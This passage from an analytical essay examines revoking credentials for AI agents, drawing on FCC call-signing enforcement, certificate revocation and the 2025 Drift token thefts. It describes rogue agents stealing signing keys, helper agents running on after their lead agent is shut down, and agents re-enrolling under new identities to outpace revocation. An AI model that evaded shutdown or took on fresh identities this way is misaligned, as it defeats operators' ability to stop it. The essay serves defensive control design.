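The FCC first dealt with carriers that signed calls using another company's certificate. Under its *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2025), which took effect on 18 September 2025, a carrier may still hire someone to sign its calls but must choose the attestation level itself and use its own certificate. More than 550 carriers joined the scheme during 2025, most of them between June and September. The change made signatures more useful for tracing calls, because they now identify the carrier responsible. It didn't make carriers more truthful about their customers, and the FCC was still proposing a ban on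 false attestation levels eight months later.

The FCC also keeps a registry, the Robocall Mitigation Database, in which carriers must describe how they prevent illegal calls. Carriers may accept calls only from companies on the list, which had 10,872 entries in April 2026. The FCC can use the registry to identify whom to pursue, but the Industry Traceback Group found some filings made under stolen company identities.

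Removing carriers has been harder than listing them. In December 2024 the FCC ordered the removal of more than 2,000 entries for breaking its filing rules. STI-GA compared these with its own list and found only 52 that might also have had permission to sign. By the end of 2025, just seven had faced losing their signing tokens. Some of the others had a second entry under an affiliate's name, and some quickly filed again with the FCC's help. STI-GA says it moved slowly to avoid cutting off legitimate carriers.

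STI-GA has enforced its payment rules more strictly than its rules against misuse. In 2025 it revoked the tokens of 99 carriers for unpaid fees and of 99 for failing to supply the revenue data it uses to set fees, and it later reinstated 60 in all. The FCC reports that STI-GA has never permanently revoked a token for misuse on its own initiative. It has acted after FCC enforcement, and it told the FCC that other carriers it had contacted about false attestation levels corrected the problem. Carriers fund and run STI-GA, which may make it reluctant to expel them. It also relied on formal complaints, and the FCC now wants it to gather evidence itself.

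Tracing has worked better. Investigators can see immediately from a signature which carrier to ask, and in 2025 the originating carrier had signed the call in 65% of traces. These were all suspected illegal calls, so the figure can't be applied to calls in general. ZipDX found that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it analysed, which suggests that removing a few dozen companies could make a large difference.

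Tracing stops calls only if someone acts on the results. Consumer advocates told the FCC that other carriers kept accepting scam calls from SK Teleco after repeated traces identified it as the source. An average of 30 or more carriers also appeared in traces for the first time each month. Some of these may be old offenders under new names, though the data don't show how many.

In May 2026 the FCC proposed closing several of these gaps. Carriers would have to check the owners, address and record of any company that sends them calls, and STI-GA would have to make similar checks before issuing a token. The proposal would also ban carriers from deliberately sending calls over old circuits to strip the signature. In *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2025*, TransNexus suspects that some carriers do this to "launder their identity". Most carriers would also have to block unsigned calls that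 reach them over internet links, except emergency calls and calls entering from abroad.

### How far the comparison holds for agents

The telephone network has far fewer signers than the web could have. The FCC can list nearly every carrier, knows which country each claims to operate from, and can order other carriers to stop accepting a bad carrier's calls. On the web, anyone with a domain can sign requests from any country, and no regulator keeps a list of signers. If the FCC struggles to remove bad signers from a registry of about 11,000, they would probably be even harder to remove from an open scheme such as Web Bot Auth.

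A private directory such as Visa's may do better than either. STI-GA has to admit a carrier that has the right paperwork, while Visa can turn down an agent operator it doesn't trust. Visa may also have more reason to turn operators down, because its member banks can lose money on a fraudulent purchase, whereas a phone carrier still gets paid for carrying a fraudulent call.

Websites also have more freedom than phone carriers to refuse unsigned traffic. A carrier that drops a call may cut off a patient trying to reach a doctor, and the FCC was still asking for comments on compulsory blocking five years after signing began. An online shop can require signatures at checkout without anyone's permission. This gives agent credentials an advantage over call signing on sites that can do without unsigned visitors.

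On public web pages, agent authentication is at a disadvantage compared with call signing. Carriers are supposed to sign every internet call, whether a person or a machine is calling, so an unsigned call would be suspicious in itself if coverage ever became nearly complete. An unsigned web request can't be suspicious in the same way while people's browsers send their requests unsigned.

Old equipment is much less of a problem on the web. Web Bot Auth signatures can pass through proxies intact, so honest agents shouldn't lose their signatures in transit the way honest callers do.

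A robocaller has to reach thousands of people to find one who will pay, which gives carriers time to notice a pattern and block later calls. Even a fivefold difference in risk between A- and C-attested calls is useful for that filtering. A rogue agent, however, may need only one accepted request, to rent a server or copy a private file, and the site can't stop that request by distrusting the signer afterwards.

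## Revoking agent credentials at scale

Revocation can't undo a request that a site has already accepted. Its value depends on how many later requests it prevents, which depends on how quickly it takes effect.

### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time during which a thief or rogue agent can use a credential:

exposure window = time to detect misuse + time to decide + time until verifiers stop accepting the credential

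Suppose a thief copies Brightcart's signing key. Brightcart notices after seven days and takes another hour to decide to withdraw the key. Shops may store a copy of Brightcart's key directory for up to 24 hours, so a shop could accept the stolen key for up to 193 hours after the theft (168 + 1 + 24). The table shows what happens if shops keep their copies for only five minutes.

| Time to detect | Shops keep keys for | Exposure window | Saved by the shorter cache |
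|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 24 hours | 193 hours | |
| 7 days | 5 minutes | 169.1 hours | 12% |
| 1 hour | 24 hours | 26 hours | |
| 1 hour | 5 minutes | 2.1 hours | 92% |

A shop waits the full 24 hours only if it downloaded the directory just before Brightcart changed it. If shops refresh their copies at random times, the average wait is 12 hours.

Slow detection is realistic, since the key that OpenAI's agents stole in July 2026 still worked six days later. A company that detects thefts this slowly would gain more from noticing them sooner than from shortening its cache lifetime. Once it can detect a theft within an hour, the cache accounts for most of the time a stolen key keeps working.

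Parakhin (2026) calculates in *The Bureaucracy of Speed* that even a 60-second revocation delay allows about 6,000 unauthorised calls, or 100 a second. At that rate, the 2.1 hours in the last row would allow about 750,000.

### Withdrawing a key under Web Bot Auth

Web Bot Auth has no revocation message. In their June 2026 draft, Meunier and Major advise an operator whose key has leaked to stop using it, create a new key pair and notify affected sites if possible. Brightcart would delete the stolen key from its key directory, and each shop would find out the next time it downloaded the directory. Brightcart can use ordinary web caching rules to state how long shops may keep their copies. It can also give each key an expiry date, and the sample key in the draft lasts 30 days.

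Notifying sites is hard because Brightcart has no complete list of whom to warn. Any site can check Brightcart's signatures without telling Brightcart, and a thief may have visited sites that Brightcart's own agents never used.

With a shorter cache time, every site that follows the rules stops accepting a deleted key sooner, but traffic increases and the system becomes less reliable. If 100,000 sites store Brightcart's directory, a 24-hour cache means roughly one download a second, and a five-minute cache means about 333. With the five-minute cache, a ten-minute outage at Brightcart would also leave its legitimate orders unverified at all of those sites. Any site that gave the thief a session token has to cancel that token separately, because deleting the key doesn't affect it.

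Short signature lifetimes don't solve the problem either. If each of Brightcart's signatures lasts one minute, a copied signature stops working within a minute, but someone who copied the key can keep making new signatures until shops reject the key.

Deleting a key from the directory also depends on the key's owner. A rogue agent that published its own key has no reason to delete it, so each site has to block the agent's address on its own or rely on a list such as Cloudflare's. If the thief controls Brightcart's web server as well as its key, he can put the key back after Brightcart deletes it.

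### How browsers handled revoked certificates

Browsers have had to handle revoked keys since the 1990s. A website certificate is a signed statement from a certificate authority that a public key belongs to a particular domain name. If someone steals the matching secret key, the site's owner can ask the authority to revoke the certificate, but browsers still need a way to check whether it has been revoked.

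Certificate authorities first published lists of revoked certificates, but the lists grew long, and browsers could be using copies that were days old. Authorities then let browsers look up a single certificate's status online while loading a page. These lookups slowed browsing and revealed to the authority which sites people visited, and sometimes the authority's server didn't respond.

If browsers had refused to open a page whenever a certificate authority didn't answer a status check, one authority's outage would have taken thousands of sites offline. Most browsers therefore opened the page anyway, which made the check nearly useless against a thief. To pose as a bank with the bank's stolen key, a thief normally has to intercept a customer's connection, which also lets him block the status check. Adam Langley, a Google engineer, made this argument in 2012 when he announced that Chrome would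 drop routine online checks. Browsers have since relied more on compact lists of revoked certificates that they download in advance.

A shop that can't reach Brightcart's directory faces the same choice. *Provable Authority* (2026), which sets out a protocol for checking whether an agent has the authority it claims, bases the choice on risk. A credential can be revoked while its signature and expiry date are still valid, so verifiers also need a recent status report. The protocol sets a separate maximum age for each kind of evidence and transaction. A shop might accept a day-old report from an agent reading product pages but require one less than a minute old at checkout.

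Certificate authorities have also shortened how long certificates are valid, so that a stolen one stops working sooner even if the browser receives no notice of the theft. managed IP's *maximum validity period for all tls ssl certificates will be reduced* (2025) gives the schedule agreed by the CA/Browser Forum, the group of certificate authorities and browser makers that sets the rules.

| Certificates issued from | Longest permitted life |
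|---|---|
| before 15 March 2026 | 398 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

Since March 2026, the CA/Browser Forum's (2026) rules, last updated on 7 September 2026, have counted a certificate as short-lived if it lasts no more than seven days. A certificate authority doesn't have to revoke these certificates within the usual deadline, because they will soon expire anyway.

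Short lifetimes work better for certificates than for Web Bot Auth signatures because a thief can't renew a certificate with the stolen key alone. He would also have to show the certificate authority that he controls the domain. This advantage disappears if the site's owner keeps the same key when renewing, since the thief can then use the new certificate too. The advantage also depends on the authority refusing applicants who shouldn't get certificates, and Fox Tempest kept obtaining new 72-hour certificates.

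### Revoking 83,267 certificates at once

In July 2024 DigiCert, a large certificate authority, had to revoke 83,267 certificates within 24 hours. They belonged to 6,807 customers, according to SecurityWeek's *DigiCert Revoking 83,000 Certificates of 6,800 Customers*.

DigiCert (2024) traces the revocation to a missing underscore. Customers could prove control of a domain by publishing a random value in its DNS records. In one version of this check, the value had to begin with an underscore so that it could never match a real domain name. A redesign that began in August 2019 left the underscore out of about 0.4% of the applicable checks. The chance of a match was negligible, but the rules required DigiCert to revoke any certificate with a faulty domain check within 24 hours.

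Rowley (2024), in *DigiCert*, the company's public report on the delay, records what followed.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 July, 02:17 | DigiCert reports the fault |
| 29 July, 22:36 | DigiCert identifies the certificates and warns customers |
| 30 July, 11:33 | DigiCert learns that a customer has asked a court to stop the revocation |
| 30 July, 19:01 | the court grants a temporary order |
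| 30 July, 19:52 | DigiCert extends the deadline for everyone to as much as 120 hours |
| 3 August, 19:30 | DigiCert finishes revoking the website certificates |

Many customers missed the emailed warning, and some mistook it for phishing. Most affected customers still replaced certificates by hand. DigiCert had planned to refuse every request for more time, so it hadn't recorded which customers had good reasons. After it agreed to one delay, so many customers claimed exceptional circumstances that its staff couldn't sort the claims before the new deadline. DigiCert (2024) told customers in a status notice that revocation lists and online checks could take up to four more hours to show the change.

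DigiCert had taken nearly five years to find the fault, so the dispute over whether to revoke the certificates within one day or five concerned a tiny part of the exposure window. The episode is more useful as evidence of how long the decision to revoke can take. DigiCert knew which certificates to revoke and had a clear rule, but revoking a certificate promptly can do harm when hospitals, banks or other services depend on it. An AI company that signs for a million customers with one key would come under similar pressure to wait.

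Mass revocations also happen without any attack. *Compliance Update* (2026), from the certificate authority SSL.com, describes one in April 2026 over a departure from the validation rules, with no sign of a compromise. The CA/Browser Forum (2025) proposed a rule that would make every authority maintain a plan for mass revocation and test it each year. The makers of Firefox already required this. The Web Bot Auth draft has no such requirement for companies that sign for agents. But these companies' own software can switch keys, so they don't need thousands of customers to act on an email.

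### The Salesloft Drift thefts of 2025

Revocation is slower still when a credential connects several companies. Drift, a chat tool from the sales-software company Salesloft, answered visitors' questions on its customers' websites. To do this, it held OAuth tokens for those customers' accounts with other services, including their customer databases at Salesforce. In August 2025 attackers stole these tokens from Drift and used them to copy data from more than 700 companies.

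Google's threat researchers dated the thefts from Salesforce to 8–18 August. The thieves searched the copied data for passwords and cloud keys, which could let them into further systems. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August. But Drift also held tokens for other services, and the thieves had used some of these on 9 August to read email in Google accounts. On 28 August, eight days after the Salesforce tokens stopped working, Google announced that it had revoked the email tokens.

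Cloudflare, one of the victims, said that the thieves copied its customer-support records between 12 and 17 August and that it learned of this on 23 August. The records contained 104 of Cloudflare's own access tokens. Revoking Drift's tokens did not disable these, and Cloudflare replaced all 104. It found no sign of misuse.

Drift's tokens were valid, and each service received requests from an application its customer had approved. There was no shared signal that the application was compromised, so each company had to find out and act separately. If an AI agent connected to someone's email, calendar and bank were compromised, there would likewise be a token to track down for each service.

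Standards bodies are working on such signals. In Ganesan's design for hardware-held keys, the authenticator subscribes to OpenID Shared Signals, a standard for passing security alerts between companies. When an employer revokes an agent's login, the authenticator receives the alert and destroys the agent's keys. A separate draft, Global Token Revocation, would let one company ask another to cancel all of a user's tokens. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) lists the February 2026 version as work in progress. Either would have helped in the Drift case only if the services had subscribed in advance and someone had raised the alarm.

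### Credentials that lapse without a heartbeat

Another approach is to make credentials expire unless someone keeps renewing them. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) describes a coding agent that starts 50 helper agents and then begins to write insecure code. The operator shuts down the lead agent, but the helpers carry on because their one-hour tokens are still valid. To continue under Deochake's scheme, they would need proof that the lead agent is still running.

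1. Every ten seconds, the lead agent signs a heartbeat, a short message containing the current time slot, and sends it to its helpers.
2. When a helper wants to use a service, the service sends it a random number.
3. The helper signs this number together with its latest heartbeat.
4. The service checks both signatures, confirms that the helper belongs to that lead agent, and refuses any heartbeat more than 30 seconds old.

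If the operator stops the lead agent, the heartbeats stop too, and nobody has to send a revocation message. The longest time a helper can continue is

*W* + *h* + *ε*

where *W* is the maximum age of a heartbeat, *h* is the interval between heartbeats and *ε* is the difference between the clocks. With *W* at 30 seconds, *h* at ten and accurate clocks, the limit is 40 seconds. Deochake measured 39.2. A test with three levels of agents and shorter intervals slightly exceeded its limit, at 8.16 seconds against 8.

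Deochake, who works at the security company SentinelOne, also ran five helpers on GPT-4o-mini with a 20-second limit. After the shutdown, they made 48 more tool calls over 11.9 seconds and then none. With ordinary one-hour tokens, they made 175 calls in the 44.7 seconds he observed and could have continued for most of the hour. He describes the 40-second limit as a 90-fold improvement over one-hour tokens. The improvement over five-minute certificates is 7.5-fold.

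Heartbeats use little bandwidth. Each one is 168 bytes, so sending one to each of a million agents every ten seconds would use 16.8 megabytes a second. In a simulation where the network lost 10% of heartbeats, services wrongly refused 0.15% of requests.

Heartbeats shorten only the last part of the exposure window, because somebody still has to notice the misbehaviour and stop the agent that sends them. A rogue lead agent could keep sending heartbeats, so the operator needs to control the top key from a system that no agent can reach. A thief who copies a heartbeat key can sign new heartbeats from anywhere, and the operator then has to tell every service to reject the key. Deochake relies on secure hardware to prevent such copying.

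### Withdrawing one delegation with VERA

Agents often work for several other agents at once, so it is unclear which agents should lose access when one delegation ends. Suppose Ms Okafor's shopping agent and travel agent both use the same payments agent. If she ends the shopping agent's link to the payments agent, the payments agent should keep working for her travel agent.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, treat the agents and their delegations as a graph. An agent has authority as long as at least one unbroken chain of delegations leads to it from a trusted starting point. When someone withdraws a link *e*, the agents that should lose authority are

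*T*(*e*) = reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* without *e*)

This is the set of agents that a chain could reach before the change but not after it. In the example the set is empty, because a chain can still reach both the payments agent and the receipts agent through the travel agent.

Liu and colleagues built test workflows in LangGraph, a common toolkit for agents, and compared ways of withdrawing 1,960 individual links.

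| Method | What it revokes | Revoked exactly the right agents |
|---|---|---|
| VERA | agents left without any chain | 100% |
| cascade | the agent at the end of the link and all agents below it | 35.7% |
| cascade within one company | the same, but only that company's agents | 49.0% |

VERA scores 100% by definition, because the researchers judged every method against the set that VERA computes. The other rows are more informative. An ordinary cascade would cut off Ms Okafor's payments agent, while a cascade limited to one company can leave an agent running at another company after that agent has lost its authority.

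When several links are withdrawn at once, considering them together matters more than the order in which they are processed. If Ms Okafor withdrew both of the payments agent's links, a system that considered each separately would find another chain each time and revoke nothing. In random graphs, considering the links in a group separately missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

For 2,000 agents, VERA took about two milliseconds to identify which agents had lost authority, and a verifier took 464 milliseconds to check the signed proof. If checking time grew in proportion to the number of agents, a graph of a million agents would take almost four minutes to check. A single customer's graph would normally be much smaller.

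VERA suits an owner who wants to end a working relationship, but not an owner whose payments agent has gone rogue. That agent would keep its authority through the travel agent, so the owner would have to revoke the payments agent itself. Liu and colleagues also don't explain how revocations reach verifiers, so VERA can determine which agents should lose access but can't guarantee how soon they will.

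### Provider, customer, agent or task

What a site can revoke depends on whether each credential identifies a task, an agent, a customer or a provider. Suppose a provider runs a million agents, five for each of its 200,000 customers, and each agent begins ten tasks a day. One agent starts attacking a shop. If credentials identify tasks, agents or customers, the shop downloads a list every five minutes with one bit per credential, showing whether it is still valid. If they identify only the provider, the shop downloads a one-kilobyte key directory.

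| What the shop can revoke | Other agents it cuts off | Size of one download | Download traffic per site per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| the provider | 999,999 | 1 kB | 0.3 MB |
| the customer | 4 | 25 kB | 7 MB |
| the agent | none | 125 kB | 36 MB |
| one task | none | 1,250 kB | 360 MB |

Compression would greatly shrink the revocation lists, because nearly every entry would be the same. Reducing traffic is therefore a weak reason for a provider to sign everything with one shared key, as OpenAI appeared to do in 2025. A better reason is to avoid the tracking that separate identifiers allow.

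The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, argues for issuing a separate credential to each agent for each task. If these credentials last five minutes, sites may not need a status list, because the issuer can refuse to renew them. With a million active agents, the issuer would have to create about 3,333 credentials a second.

Revoking the narrowest credential isn't always safest. Revoking one task's credential limits the damage from a leaked token, but a rogue agent could request another credential for its next task. If the customer gave the agent its harmful instructions, the customer's other four agents may follow the same ones, so the shop should probably block them too. If a provider's key is stolen, the key itself must be revoked, because the thief can use it to sign for any customer or agent.

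### Who can order a revocation, and how to appeal

The owner of a key should always be able to revoke it. A site can safely obey a revocation order signed with a stolen key, because the key shouldn't be trusted whether the owner or the thief sent the order. VERA requires an order revoking a delegation to be signed by the company that runs the delegating agent, so that a rival can't cut off somebody else's agents.

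Owners may be slow, dishonest or impossible to find, so others need some power to act. Each site can block an agent from its own pages, and Cloudflare or Visa can remove an agent from a directory that many sites use. A court can order a revocation or, as in DigiCert's case, stop one, but nobody can order every site on the web to reject a key.

The owner also has a legal reason to make sure shops learn of the revocation. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that, at common law, someone who withdraws an agent's authority is still bound by its deal with a shop if the shop has good reason to think the agent is authorised and hasn't heard otherwise. Ms Okafor might therefore have to pay for boots that her agent ordered ten minutes after she revoked its credentials.

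Faster revocation will produce more mistakes. Suppose 100 of a million agents are rogue, and an automatic detector catches 99% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 99 rogue agents and about 1,000 honest ones. At 15 minutes per case, human review would take about 275 hours. These rates are invented, but the problem arises whenever rogue agents are rare.

An issuer can act quickly and still be able to undo mistakes if it suspends a credential before deciding whether to revoke it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives each credential four possible states: registered, active, suspended and retired. An issuer could suspend a flagged agent within seconds, hear its operator's explanation, and then restore or retire the credential, keeping the records in either case. A wrongly suspended agent would still be unable to operate until someone reviewed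 its case, so the issuer would need enough staff to review cases within hours.

Web Bot Auth lets each site decide whether to block an agent and has no appeal process. If 500 shops wrongly blocked Brightcart, it would have to persuade each one to reverse the decision. A shared directory would let it appeal once, but a mistake there would affect every shop that relies on the directory.

### Enrolling again after removal

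A rogue agent can respond to revocation by getting another identity. On average, the number of its identities that work at any moment is

working identities = new identities per hour × exposure window in hours

The table compares an agent that publishes a new key page every minute with one that gets a new entry in a reviewed directory once a week.

| New identities | 193-hour window | 26-hour window | 2.1-hour window |
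|---|---|---|---|
| one a minute | 11,580 | 1,560 | 125 |
| one a week | 1.15 | 0.15 | 0.01 |

Revocation alone can't keep up with the first agent, which would still have 125 working identities under the fastest response in the table. A site would also have to refuse unfamiliar addresses or apply one limit to all the pages on a domain. Faster revocation makes a large difference against the second agent. With a 193-hour window, that agent gets a new identity before it loses the old one, while with a 26-hour window it has a working identity only about 15% of the time.

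Faster revocation also raises the price of staying connected. A $400 identity costs about $370 a day if it lasts 26 hours, compared with $16 a day if it lasts 25 days.

Inside one company, a ledger can stop a removed agent from coming back under a new name. Zhu and Wang require a new grant from an independent authority before a descendant of a revoked agent can continue. On the open web, an issuer sees only a new applicant. If the agent uses a different person's identity each time, its details may not match any on record.
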